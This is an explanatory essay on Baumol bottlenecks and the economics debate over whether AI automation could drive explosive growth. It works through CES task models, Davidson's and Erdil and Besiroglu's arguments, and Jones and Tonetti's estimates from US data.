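# Baumol bottlenecks and the debate over explosive growth from AI

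## How can a few hard-to-automate tasks hold back a whole economy?

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, fast enough to double every 20 to 30 years. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could raise that rate about tenfold. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) used "explosive growth" to mean that the world economy grows by 30% a year and so doubles every two or three years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightened the definition by requiring world output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a crash does not count.

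Economists' standard objection to forecasts of explosive growth from AI is that output depends on many activities. If some are essential and hard to improve, getting better at the others helps less and less. The idea goes back to the Princeton economist William Baumol, who wanted to explain why city governments, theaters and universities kept running short of money.

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour of work rises steadily and activities where it hardly rises because the labor is itself what the customer wants. Teaching is his plainest example of the second kind. A factory can halve the labor that goes into an air conditioner without buyers noticing, but a school that halves its teaching hours per pupil makes the education worse. Suppose productivity and wages in factories both rise by 2% a year. The cost of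 an air conditioner stays the same. Schools have to match the wages or lose their teachers, and each teacher still teaches the same number of pupils, so the cost of a year's schooling rises by 2% a year for as long as factories keep improving. This is the Baumol effect, or cost disease, in which slowly improving activities tend to take a growing share of spending as others become relatively cheaper.

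The effect on growth depends on whether people keep buying the goods and services that become more expensive. Sometimes they stop, as with Baumol's example of the large, stately house, which had almost disappeared as the cost of running one rose. But if people keep buying both kinds of output in fixed proportion, workers gradually move into the sector where productivity is stagnant, and total growth falls toward zero. By his formula, if each sector starts with half the workers and productivity in the improving sector grows by 2% a year, total output initially grows by 1% a year. After a century, it grows by about 0.24% a year, and 88% of workers are in the stagnant sector.

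### Ten tasks

The stately house and the school differ in their elasticity of substitution, which economists write as σ. It measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, buyers raise their relative use of it by σ percent. When σ is below 1, relative use rises by less than the relative price falls, so the cheaper task's share of spending shrinks.

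Take an economy in which output, Y, requires ten equally important tasks, and let X₁ to X₁₀ stand for how much of each task gets done. The usual way to combine them is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = (0.1·X₁^ρ + 0.1·X₂^ρ + … + 0.1·X₁₀^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The symbol ρ is another way of expressing σ, and it is negative whenever σ is below 1. When σ = 1/2, ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to 1 divided by the average of the ten values of 1/X. If each task supplies 1 unit, output is 1.

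If the output of one of the ten tasks becomes unlimited, its 1/X falls to zero, the average falls from 1 to 0.9, and total output rises by 11%, from 1 to 1/0.9, or 1.11. If nine tasks become unlimited, the average falls to 0.1 and output rises only to 10, provided that none of the released workers move to the tenth task. Other values of σ give very different results.

| Change in the ten-task economy | Output if σ = 1/2 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
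|---|---|---|---|
| One task disappears | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| One task rises tenfold | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| One task becomes unlimited | 1.11 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Nine tasks rise tenfold | 5.26 | 7.94 | 8.68 |
| Nine tasks become unlimited | 10 | unlimited | unlimited |

The ceiling exists only when σ is below 1. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how tightly it constrains the United States economy. They call tasks in such an economy "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. As Baumol described, spending shifts away from the tasks whose output grows fastest. If the output of one task rises tenfold at σ = 1/2, its share of all spending drops from 10% to 1.1%, so further gains in that task apply to a smaller and smaller part of the economy.

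### A model of gradual automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones gave the objection its standard form in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a working paper from October 2017 that became a book chapter in 2019. They said they wanted to help set a research agenda. The printed chapter contains several errors, including a wrong sign on ρ in the central equation, and Charles Jones keeps a corrected copy on his website.

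Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny. They start from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which σ equals 1 and each newly automated task raises both the growth rate and the capital share, the part of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. This fits the twentieth century poorly, because US growth and the US capital share stayed roughly level while automation continued. They therefore set σ below 1, which introduces the Baumol effect.

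In their economy, capital does a share β of all tasks and people do the rest. Capital, K, spreads evenly over the automated tasks, and labor, L, over the others. A stands for general productivity:

Y = A·[β·(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)·(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Unlike the idle workers in the ten-task example, people here move to the tasks that remain. Automation then sets off a race between two forces, which shows in the ratio of capital's income to labor's:

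capital share / labor share = (β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) · (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The first term rises with automation, because capital earns the income from more tasks. The second falls as machines accumulate, because the price of their output drops and buyers don't buy enough extra to make up for it. Suppose σ is 1/2, machines do five of the ten tasks, and there are two units of capital for each unit of labor. Capital then earns a third of all income. Automating a sixth task raises its share to 53%. To bring the share back to a third, capital per worker has to grow to 2.25 times its old level.

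Automation also has a less obvious effect when σ is below 1. It works like an improvement in workers rather than machines, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Each time the share of tasks done by humans halves, the same number of people can put twice as much labor into each remaining task, and there are half as many scarce tasks holding down total output. At σ = 1/2, these two changes together have the same effect as quadrupling the workforce. Capital, meanwhile, has to be spread over more tasks, so automation raises output only if machines are already plentiful enough.

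Continuing automation can sustain growth indefinitely, even with a fixed population. In their best-known simulation, Aghion and colleagues begin with no automated tasks and automate a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year, enough to make effective labor grow by 2% a year (with σ = 1/2, that fraction is 1%). Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and growth settles at a steady rate. The capital share rises from zero to about one third and stays there. People do a vanishing fraction of the work but still collect about two thirds of the income, because everything machines make has become cheap.

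This result is striking but sensitive to its assumptions. It requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If tasks are automated too fast for investment to keep up, the capital share can instead go to 100%, and output then grows in proportion to the capital stock. The simulation also holds the rate of investment constant, which the economist Seth Benzell criticized in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a pair of public evaluations of the chapter. In his own work, automation shifts income away from young workers, who do the saving, and the drop in saving can leave later generations poorer.

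A second simulation in the chapter adds 2% annual growth in general productivity and times automation so that the capital share stays constant for 150 years. Growth then rises every year, at an increasing pace. The same equations, still with σ below 1, can therefore produce steady or accelerating growth, depending on how fast automation proceeds and what else improves. Aghion and colleagues wrote that economists did not know enough to settle those assumptions.

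### Automating research

Machines may also take over the work of finding new technology. To study this, the chapter applies the same structure to the idea production function, the formula that turns research inputs into new ideas:

new ideas per year = A^φ · (combined output of the research tasks)

Here A is the existing stock of technology, and φ describes how that stock affects further research. If φ is 1, a constant research effort yields constant growth. If φ is below 1, the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain as technology advances, so a country needs ever more researchers to maintain its growth rate. The evidence suggests that φ is well below 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which implies that technology grows about a third as fast as research effort, so 1 − φ is about 3.

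With σ below 1, human researchers are the scarce input once capital is abundant, so they limit the pace of research. If research also consists of ten equal tasks, with σ = 1/2, and machines go from doing five of them to doing six, the researchers concentrate on the remaining four and their effective number rises by 56%. Using Bloom's estimate, the level of technology ends up about 16% higher than it would have been, and growth then returns to its original rate. Economists call this a level effect. A single round of automation has a growth effect, meaning a permanently higher growth rate, only in the special case of φ = 1.

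Continuous automation is another matter. If a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks goes to machines every year, effective research effort grows every year even when the number of researchers does not. The long-run growth rate of technology becomes

(growth from automation + growth in the number of researchers) / (1 − φ)

If automation raises effective research effort by 2% a year and the number of researchers stays constant, technology grows by about 0.67% a year on Bloom's estimate. This is a real gain, since technology would not grow at all in the long run without automation, but it is far below the 30% a year associated with explosive growth.

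The chapter argues for keeping σ below 1 in research. If it were above 1, researchers would be dispensable, and ordinary capital investment alone would produce explosive growth, without further automation.

### When growth does explode

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy can produce infinite output. A Type II result means that the feedback in the model's equations outweighs all their sources of diminishing returns. An economy could reach the 30% threshold without either kind of explosion.

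Full automation of goods production gives a Type I explosion, as long as technology keeps improving. Output becomes A·K, labor no longer contributes, and the growth rate equals the growth rate of technology plus the investment rate times A, minus the depreciation rate. If technology improves by 2% a year, people invest a quarter of output, capital depreciates at 5% a year, and A starts at one third, growth is about 5% at first, 14% after 35 years, and 30% only after 70.

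Full automation of research can produce the stronger Type II explosion even if people still make all the goods. Better technology raises output, and part of that output becomes capital, which does more research. This requires φ to be greater than zero, meaning that existing ideas make new ones easier to find. Bloom's estimate of φ is about −2, from which Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would not sustain even ordinary exponential growth with a constant population. They add that the figure for the whole economy may be misleading. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as its research workforce, which implies a φ of about 0.8 if chip research does not depend on other industries.

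Growth can also explode with some tasks still in human hands, provided that σ is not below 1. The chapter works out the case of σ = 1, the middle column of the table above, where every task is essential and yet none imposes a ceiling. Write a for the automated share of goods tasks, r for the automated share of research tasks, and η for the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology raises output. A Type II explosion follows when

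[η/(1 − a)] · [r/(1 − φ)] > 1

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published an answer from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that explains the product as the strength of a feedback loop. The first bracket is the effect of ideas on capital, and the second is the effect of capital on ideas. Growth becomes explosive if one trip around the loop amplifies the initial increase. With η = 1 and Bloom's estimate, this requires the two automated shares, if equal, to each exceed three quarters. The economist Philip Trammell discovered that the printed proof of the condition for explosive growth was wrong, but the condition is right. Trammell supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT's answer contains another, which Jones called elegant.

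If machines do everything in both goods production and research, a Type II explosion follows for any value of φ below 1. Trammell, the other evaluator for The Unjournal, thought this could have been the chapter's headline result and complained that it is "not even quite stated". His complaint is fair. Readers who know only the simulation with steady growth may cite the chapter as a prediction that AI cannot speed growth up much, but that simulation is only one of the cases it covers. Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, use the same kind of model to argue for explosive growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, though he expects weak links to slow the process.

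### Three technological limits

Aghion and colleagues also list what might prevent these explosions. The most direct obstacle is that some essential tasks may never be automated. If σ is below 1, even a small share of such tasks rules out both types of explosion, unless that share keeps shrinking fast enough. An appendix describes an extreme case in which one human step in innovation stops growth altogether. Machines complete the early stage of each innovation almost instantly, so every new product becomes obsolete almost at once, and nobody has a reason to pay for the human stage that follows.

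Ideas may also become harder for machines to find, as they have for people. The chapter gives two reasons why research gets harder. One is the burden of knowledge, which grows because human researchers must spend more and more years learning what others have discovered. An AI that can absorb far more of the literature might escape this burden. The other is that the easy discoveries are made first, and AI, in the chapter's fishing metaphor, "would not change what is in the pond". It matters a great deal how much of the measured decline comes from each, but the aggregate estimate of φ does not separate them.

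The remaining limit applies even if machines do every task and a superintelligence directs them. Some essential inputs are constrained by physical laws that intelligence cannot change. Computing speed rose by a factor of about 10¹¹ between the Colossus machine of 1943 and the fastest supercomputer of 2016. Power plants became only modestly more efficient over the same period, and Carnot's theorem, which caps the share of heat that any engine can turn into work, leaves little room for further gains. Economic growth did not accelerate in those decades. In the ten-task economy, even if nine tasks improve without limit, total output cannot exceed ten times the output of the tenth.

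This last argument is weaker against explosive growth than against infinite output. Carnot's theorem limits how much electricity a plant can get from its fuel, but not how many plants an economy can build. Aghion and colleagues concede that if machines can do the remaining tasks at low cost, output can still grow in proportion to capital, and the growth rate can even rise if those tasks improve somewhat. Such an economy's growth rate would depend on how quickly machines can build more machines.

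## Can growth explode while some tasks still need people?

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) starts from estimates that growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson explains the acceleration by a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, the extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Output per person there has grown at close to 2% a year ever since.

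Labor had stopped being an accumulable input, one that people can increase by reinvesting output. Machines are accumulable, but adding more of them does little for an economy without more people to run them. AI systems that could do any job would remove this limit, because a firm could invest in more workers just as it invests in more buildings. More ideas would again lead to more output, more workers and more ideas, and Davidson expects growth would speed up as it did before 1900.

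The evidence for the old loop is suggestive. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another for thousands of years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Davidson grants that other causes may explain part of this, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals to domesticate. The output data from before 1500 are also so poor that they could fit a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution.

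### Davidson's answer on bottlenecks

The loop is complete only if AI can replace people in every task. Davidson accepts the argument by Aghion and colleagues that one essential task that never improves will eventually limit how fast the whole economy grows. But he questions whether such a task will exist, and whether it would rule out explosive growth if it did.

Davidson admits that it is speculative whether any tasks will always need people. Humans may have a finite set of abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks, and once machines have them all there is nothing left to automate. Firms might also reorganize their work to avoid a task that machines can't do. The most durable exceptions are jobs where customers want a human, such as carers, athletes and priests. Davidson doubts that these alone could stop explosive growth, because any group that did not share the preference could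 grow explosively on its own. He adds that with σ below 1, the share of spending on human services would approach 100%, and he thinks it unlikely that everyone would let the share spent on resources and weapons fall toward zero when rivals might not do the same. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a country could spend a shrinking share of its income on ever cheaper weapons and still get more of them every year.

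His other, stronger answer is that a fixed share of human tasks rules out a growth rate that rises forever but still allows a surge. While human carers account for a small part of spending, rapid growth in everything else can raise total growth, and the surge ends only when care becomes a large part of the economy. Even if some human tasks always remained, growth could keep rising if machines took over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year (half, then two thirds, then three quarters) and technology also improved.

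The size of the surge depends partly on how fast people can change jobs. In his calculations, Davidson assumes workers move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones, but he thinks friction is likely and would lower the boost. Investment in capital also limits how fast output can grow. At the investment and depreciation rates in the earlier example of full automation, growth of 30% requires each unit of capital to yield 1.4 units of output a year, about four times the starting value in that example.

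Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, though he wrote that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He gave a 45% chance that AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive by 2080, an 80% chance that such AI would have a strong tendency to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would get in the way. The last two figures make explosive growth about 60% likely once such AI exists. Erdil and Besiroglu cite his 30% as though it already assumed advanced AI, but that is half his actual estimate under that assumption. In his main text he gives only cautious minimums, more than 10% overall and more than a third if such AI arrives. He said he had done very little research on unforeseen bottlenecks, so the 25% he allows for them is little more than a guess.

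Two years later, Davidson built bottlenecks into a simulation. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes its three CES production functions, which cover goods and services, hardware research, and software research. He set tighter bottlenecks for goods and services than for research, because a billion fast AI minds could do a great deal of science but could not build houses without materials and equipment. According to his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), even unlimited cognitive labor raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Further growth requires new machines or better technology, and AI would help produce both.

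In the median run, AI goes from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in 3.6 years. This measures what AI could readily do, but firms might take much longer to adopt it. Davidson has since studied the question again with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, using a model of a network of research fields. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

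### Growth from AI workers

Erdil and Besiroglu make three arguments for explosive growth and rate each objection. For two of the arguments, they assume that AI can replace people across the economy.

One of these is a more exact version of Davidson's feedback loop. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when every accumulable input rises by 1% and technology stays the same. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Growth accelerates whenever

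r + d > 1

Bloom's figures give an r of about 0.32, so d has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Today the main accumulable input is capital, which earns roughly 30% of income, so d is about 0.3 and r + d is well below 1. If AI also made labor accumulable, investors could copy every factory along with its workers, and d would be close to 1. Because d only has to exceed 0.68, growth could still accelerate if some inputs, such as land, couldn't be copied. But if some essential tasks still need people and σ is below 1, d falls toward zero as the other inputs accumulate, and the acceleration stops.

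Their next argument doesn't depend on new technology. If AI workers are cheap enough, an economy can grow by 30% a year just by building more of them and the machines they use. Under the review's assumptions, this happens when an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people invest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost at $15,000, from hardware prices at the time and a best guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that cost, the economy would have to invest 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country. But the estimate was very loose. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, a figure they also considered, the economy would have to invest its entire output. They also left out the cost of robots.

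Adding AI workers does not add human customers, either, so for output to rise thirtyfold, the existing population has to consume or invest thirty times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in this objection and think it would matter most if AI failed to speed up research. But they reply that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new invention.

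### From tenfold to a hundredfold

Their remaining argument allows for bottlenecks. Suppose people keep doing a share f of all tasks, while AI makes the output of the others practically unlimited. With ρ below zero, the unlimited tasks drop out of the CES formula, which leaves

Y = (f·X^ρ)^(1/ρ) = f^(1/ρ)·X

where X is the amount of each human task. If nobody changes jobs, X stays at 1. With f = 10% and σ = 1/2, output is then 10, the ceiling from the ten-task table. But automation has released nine tenths of the workforce. If all these people move to the human tasks, X rises to 1/f, and

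Y = f^(1/ρ)·(1/f) = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The tenth task now has ten times as many workers, so total output is 100 instead of 10. The table below shows the result for other values. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated all the columns except the one for σ = 1/2, which comes from applying their formula to the ten-task example.

| Share of tasks that people keep | σ = 1/3 (ρ = −2) | σ = 1/2 (ρ = −1) | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) |
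|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 | 400 | 36,000 | 64 million |
| 10% | 32 | 100 | 3,200 | 1 million |
| 25% | 8 | 16 | 128 | 4,100 |

The larger numbers assume that AI does an unlimited amount of every automated task, so they are not forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that this assumption inflates the results when f and ρ are close to zero. It matters even in the middle of the table. If AI supplies ten times the old amount of each automated task, the ten-task economy reaches 10 instead of 100, even after everyone has moved to the last task. With a hundred times, it reaches 53. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, far too few for either case.

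People switching jobs matters just as much. At f = 10%, it multiplies output by ten whatever the value of σ. If people could not switch, output in the table's worst case (f = 25% and σ = 1/3) would double instead of rising eightfold.

No one knows f either. Erdil and Besiroglu think it is small, but concede that nothing in this argument rules out 25% or more. They regard the argument as a fallback in case their other two fail, and as the least robust of the three.

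### How quickly the gains arrive

All these gains are one-time increases in the level of output, so they produce explosive growth only if they arrive quickly. At 30% a year, output grows eightfold in 8 years, 32-fold in 13 and a hundredfold in about 17.5. If the hundredfold gain took 50 years, growth would average just under 10% a year, still about three times the recent rate.

Timing explains an apparent contradiction in the review. When Erdil and Besiroglu discuss the difficulty of making AI reliable, they say that f = 25% with σ = 1/3 could plausibly block explosive growth. When they discuss people's taste for human services, they say that the same values could allow explosive growth if the transition takes less than a decade. They also count a single year of sufficiently fast growth as explosive, whereas Davidson's 30% estimate refers to a period of more than ten years, so an eightfold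 gain could meet their definition but not his.

One objection is that automation will be too slow for explosive growth, because some tasks, perhaps those that need robots, require vastly more computing power and data than others. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would mean growth of only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that detailed forecasts of AI development support a delay of at most about 30 to 40 years, and that the gains would not be spread evenly.

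Suppose machines take over one of the ten tasks every five years and workers move immediately to the remaining tasks. With σ = 1/2 and unlimited output from the machines, the first takeover raises output by 23%, or about 4% a year. The ninth quadruples output, which is 32% growth a year. Growth becomes explosive only in the last five of the 45 years, even though the pace of automation is constant.

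When tasks are stronger complements, even more of the gain comes from automating the last ones. Suppose automating a task raises its output a hundredfold and nobody changes jobs. Automating all ten tasks then raises total output a hundredfold, whatever the value of σ. If σ is 2/3, automating the first nine tasks multiplies total output by 28, and automating the tenth multiplies it again by less than four. If σ is 1/6, the first nine add only 58%, and the tenth multiplies output by 63. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if full automation is possible, it is hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth. In their review, they rate it "unlikely" (a probability of 10% to 33%) that slow automation will prevent such growth. But the argument depends on automating the last task, because if σ is 1/6 and people still do the tenth task, total output rises by only 58%.

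### Land, energy and human company

An economy without human bottlenecks could still run short of energy or land. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only 1.5% of habitable land. Even with no gain in efficiency, that leaves room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold, enough for explosive growth lasting less than two decades. These figures indicate how much output could grow, but not how fast. On speed, Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate, but AI would help with the building.

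They take the objection from history more seriously. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold after farming began, before slow population growth stopped the acceleration. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that some new bottleneck will appear before growth rises another tenfold. That estimate is weak because it is based on only one past bottleneck. They rate this objection "unlikely" as well.

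Governments could also create bottlenecks by law, for example by barring AI from courtrooms or hospitals unless a person supervises it. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades. England restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers got both out of the country. Erdil and Besiroglu rate it "unlikely" that regulation would prevent explosive growth, and give the same rating to the possibility that AI remains too unreliable to work without human checks.

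They are more dismissive of the idea that a preference for human therapists, teachers or chess players will stop explosive growth, rating it "very unlikely", or 1% to 10%. They guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of today's tasks and that σ is around 0.7, which implies a gain of thousands or tens of thousands of times. Their confidence depends heavily on σ. At σ = 1/3, the same shares give gains of 32 to 89 times, and those gains require that nearly everyone can become a therapist, a teacher or something similar.

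A preference for human services could also slow GDP growth even while energy use, chip production and military strength grow explosively. Once people spend most of their money on one another's time, cheap machine-made goods add little to GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu care more about such physical changes than about output statistics, so they would not treat a bottleneck in measured GDP as decisive.

They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%) if AI can do most or all tasks, and they call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary from Epoch AI, the research group where both worked, puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even". Assuming that AI can do most or all tasks sets aside much of the disagreement about which tasks it will be able to do.

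The conclusion also depends on whether the objections are independent. Erdil and Besiroglu label five of them "unlikely". If each had a 20% chance of being right and they were independent, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the chance is higher because the objections tend to be right or wrong together. AI that can get around one bottleneck can probably get around others, and several of the objections hold only if σ is low. Their evidence that σ is not that low comes from studies of how easily US producers substitute machines for workers, which may differ from how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

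## How large is the limit in US data and simulations?

Almost every result so far depends on σ, but few economists have tried to measure it for tasks. Jones and Tonetti start from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, a related number that economists have estimated many times.

The two numbers differ because higher wages can shift work toward machines in two ways. Suppose machines do five of ten tasks and people do the rest. If wages rise, the human tasks become more expensive and buyers shift a little toward the machine tasks, by an amount that depends on σ. Firms may also hand a sixth task to machines. Estimates from studies of capital and labor include both effects, so they should be higher than σ. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat them as an upper bound on σ.

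The estimates vary a good deal. A literature survey by Gechert and colleagues puts the average at 0.3, Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Knoblach and co-authors combined earlier US estimates and got 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti's choice of 0.3 for σ is reasonable, but an upper bound does not show how far below it the true value lies, and the top of Knoblach's range would allow a much higher σ.

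Charles Jones has also used a higher value of σ. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.5, which comes from Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates are above 1, in which case there would be no ceiling.

Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of US business income going to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. The share should fall if σ is below 1. But if σ were 0.3 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, a tenfold increase in computing relative to everything else would have cut the share by more than 99%. Either computers have spread to many new tasks or σ is closer to 1, and we can't tell which from the share alone.

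### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much of past US growth came from automation. In their model, firms give each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when the machine's cost falls to the level of the worker's, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterward, because the machine keeps improving faster than a worker would. This gives

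TFP growth = improvement in people and everything else + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Official statistics cover TFP and the capital share, but nobody records what fraction of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry that a person could do in principle, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

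Output and wage data imply that labor became more productive by 2.3% a year. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks, people concentrate on fewer tasks, and at σ = 0.3 this has the same effect as making them 1.43% more productive. Automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year therefore accounts for 2.4% a year, slightly more than the whole increase. That leaves about −0.1% a year for improvement in people and everything else. Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year, the growth must have come from machines. Their share of income was only about 35%, so they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

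This calculation assumes that newly automated tasks used at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation by roboticist Hans Moravec that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If firms instead automated tasks that needed little labor, automation contributed less than calculated.

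They then imagine that machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The output of the tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that the capital share fell to almost zero, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements in machines would have added little to growth, and TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower.

| US private business | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
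|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in people and everything else, per year (at most) | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people, percentage points per year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

A higher σ weakens bottlenecks but makes automation look more important, because automating a given share of the remaining tasks then counts as a larger improvement in labor. At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of them counts as a 2% improvement. Automation then explains more than all of the measured increase, so something else must have been getting worse by 0.9% a year. A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may have become worse at some tasks or that the economy allocated its resources less well. It is at least as likely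 that σ is below 0.5 or that ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation.

The last column shows the most worrying case, in which automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. Improvement in people and everything else could then account for nearly all TFP growth, and the data would no longer show that machines mattered much more. Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the "weak link" in their results in the January version.

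The thought experiment also holds the pace of invention fixed. Inventors who could not automate new tasks would presumably have put more effort into helping people do the old ones, so the true loss would have been smaller than 87%.

Even so, the historical result is useful to both sides. Better machines on a fixed set of tasks would have run into diminishing returns, as Aghion and colleagues argued. But the economy kept growing for seven decades because machines kept taking on new tasks. So whether AI can speed up growth depends largely on whether it can help machines take on new tasks faster.

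### Why two formulas differ by a factor of ten

Jones and Tonetti also give a formula for what happens if machines become unlimited at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks now account for a share s of all spending, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2% at σ = 1/2 and by 0.9% at σ = 0.3. For a more ambitious case, they assume that half of all labor income, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work. Automating all of that work with unlimited productivity would raise GDP by 19% at σ = 0.3 (they print 18%) and by 50% at σ = 1/2, and would more than triple it at σ = 3/4.

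These gains look tiny beside the hundredfold and millionfold increases that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated. Part of the difference is that Erdil and Besiroglu automate more of the economy and often use a higher σ. But the two formulas give different answers even for the same economy. With f for the share of tasks that people keep, and all tasks equally important, f equals 1 − s and the formulas become

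- Jones and Tonetti: (1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ))
- Erdil and Besiroglu: (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

The exponents differ by 1, so Erdil and Besiroglu's gain is always 1/f times larger. In their version, the workers whom AI replaces move to the remaining tasks, while in the other they do nothing.

| Ten-task economy | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
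| One task unlimited | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Nine tasks unlimited | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

The version in which workers move is the better guide for a change that takes decades. It is also closer to Jones and Tonetti's own full model, where labor moves freely. Yet Jones and Tonetti use the simpler formula even for a long run in which machines do 95% of tasks. At σ = 0.3, that formula gives a 3.6-fold gain. If people did all the tasks at the start and then moved into the last 5%, the gain would be 72-fold.

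The full factor of 1/f applies only if all the inputs to the remaining tasks can expand together. In the example of cognitive work, the other two thirds of GDP is split evenly between physical labor and capital. Suppose all workers earn the same, and the cognitive workers move into physical jobs and become as good at them as the existing workers. The number of people in those jobs then doubles, but the stock of machines stays the same. At σ = 0.3, GDP rises by 48%. This is well above 19% but below the 78% from Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, which requires both the workers and the machines in the remaining tasks to increase by half.

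### Growth if AI continues the past, or breaks with it

These formulas describe one-time gains. To study growth, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which a fixed share of output pays for research. Research improves machines quickly and people slowly. They chose the rate for people, 0.5% a year, by introspection. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti adopt Bloom's estimate that φ is −2, so new ideas keep getting harder to find.

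One simulation treats AI as a continuation of the past, with machines initially improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. US growth rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

In the other simulation, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, which raises their lead to 9.5 points a year. Growth is about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, output becomes infinite before 2060, so growth must pass 30% sometime after 2040. The calendar dates mean little because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend. The important result is that an explosion takes around 40 years even when every industry automates as quickly as the computer industry has.

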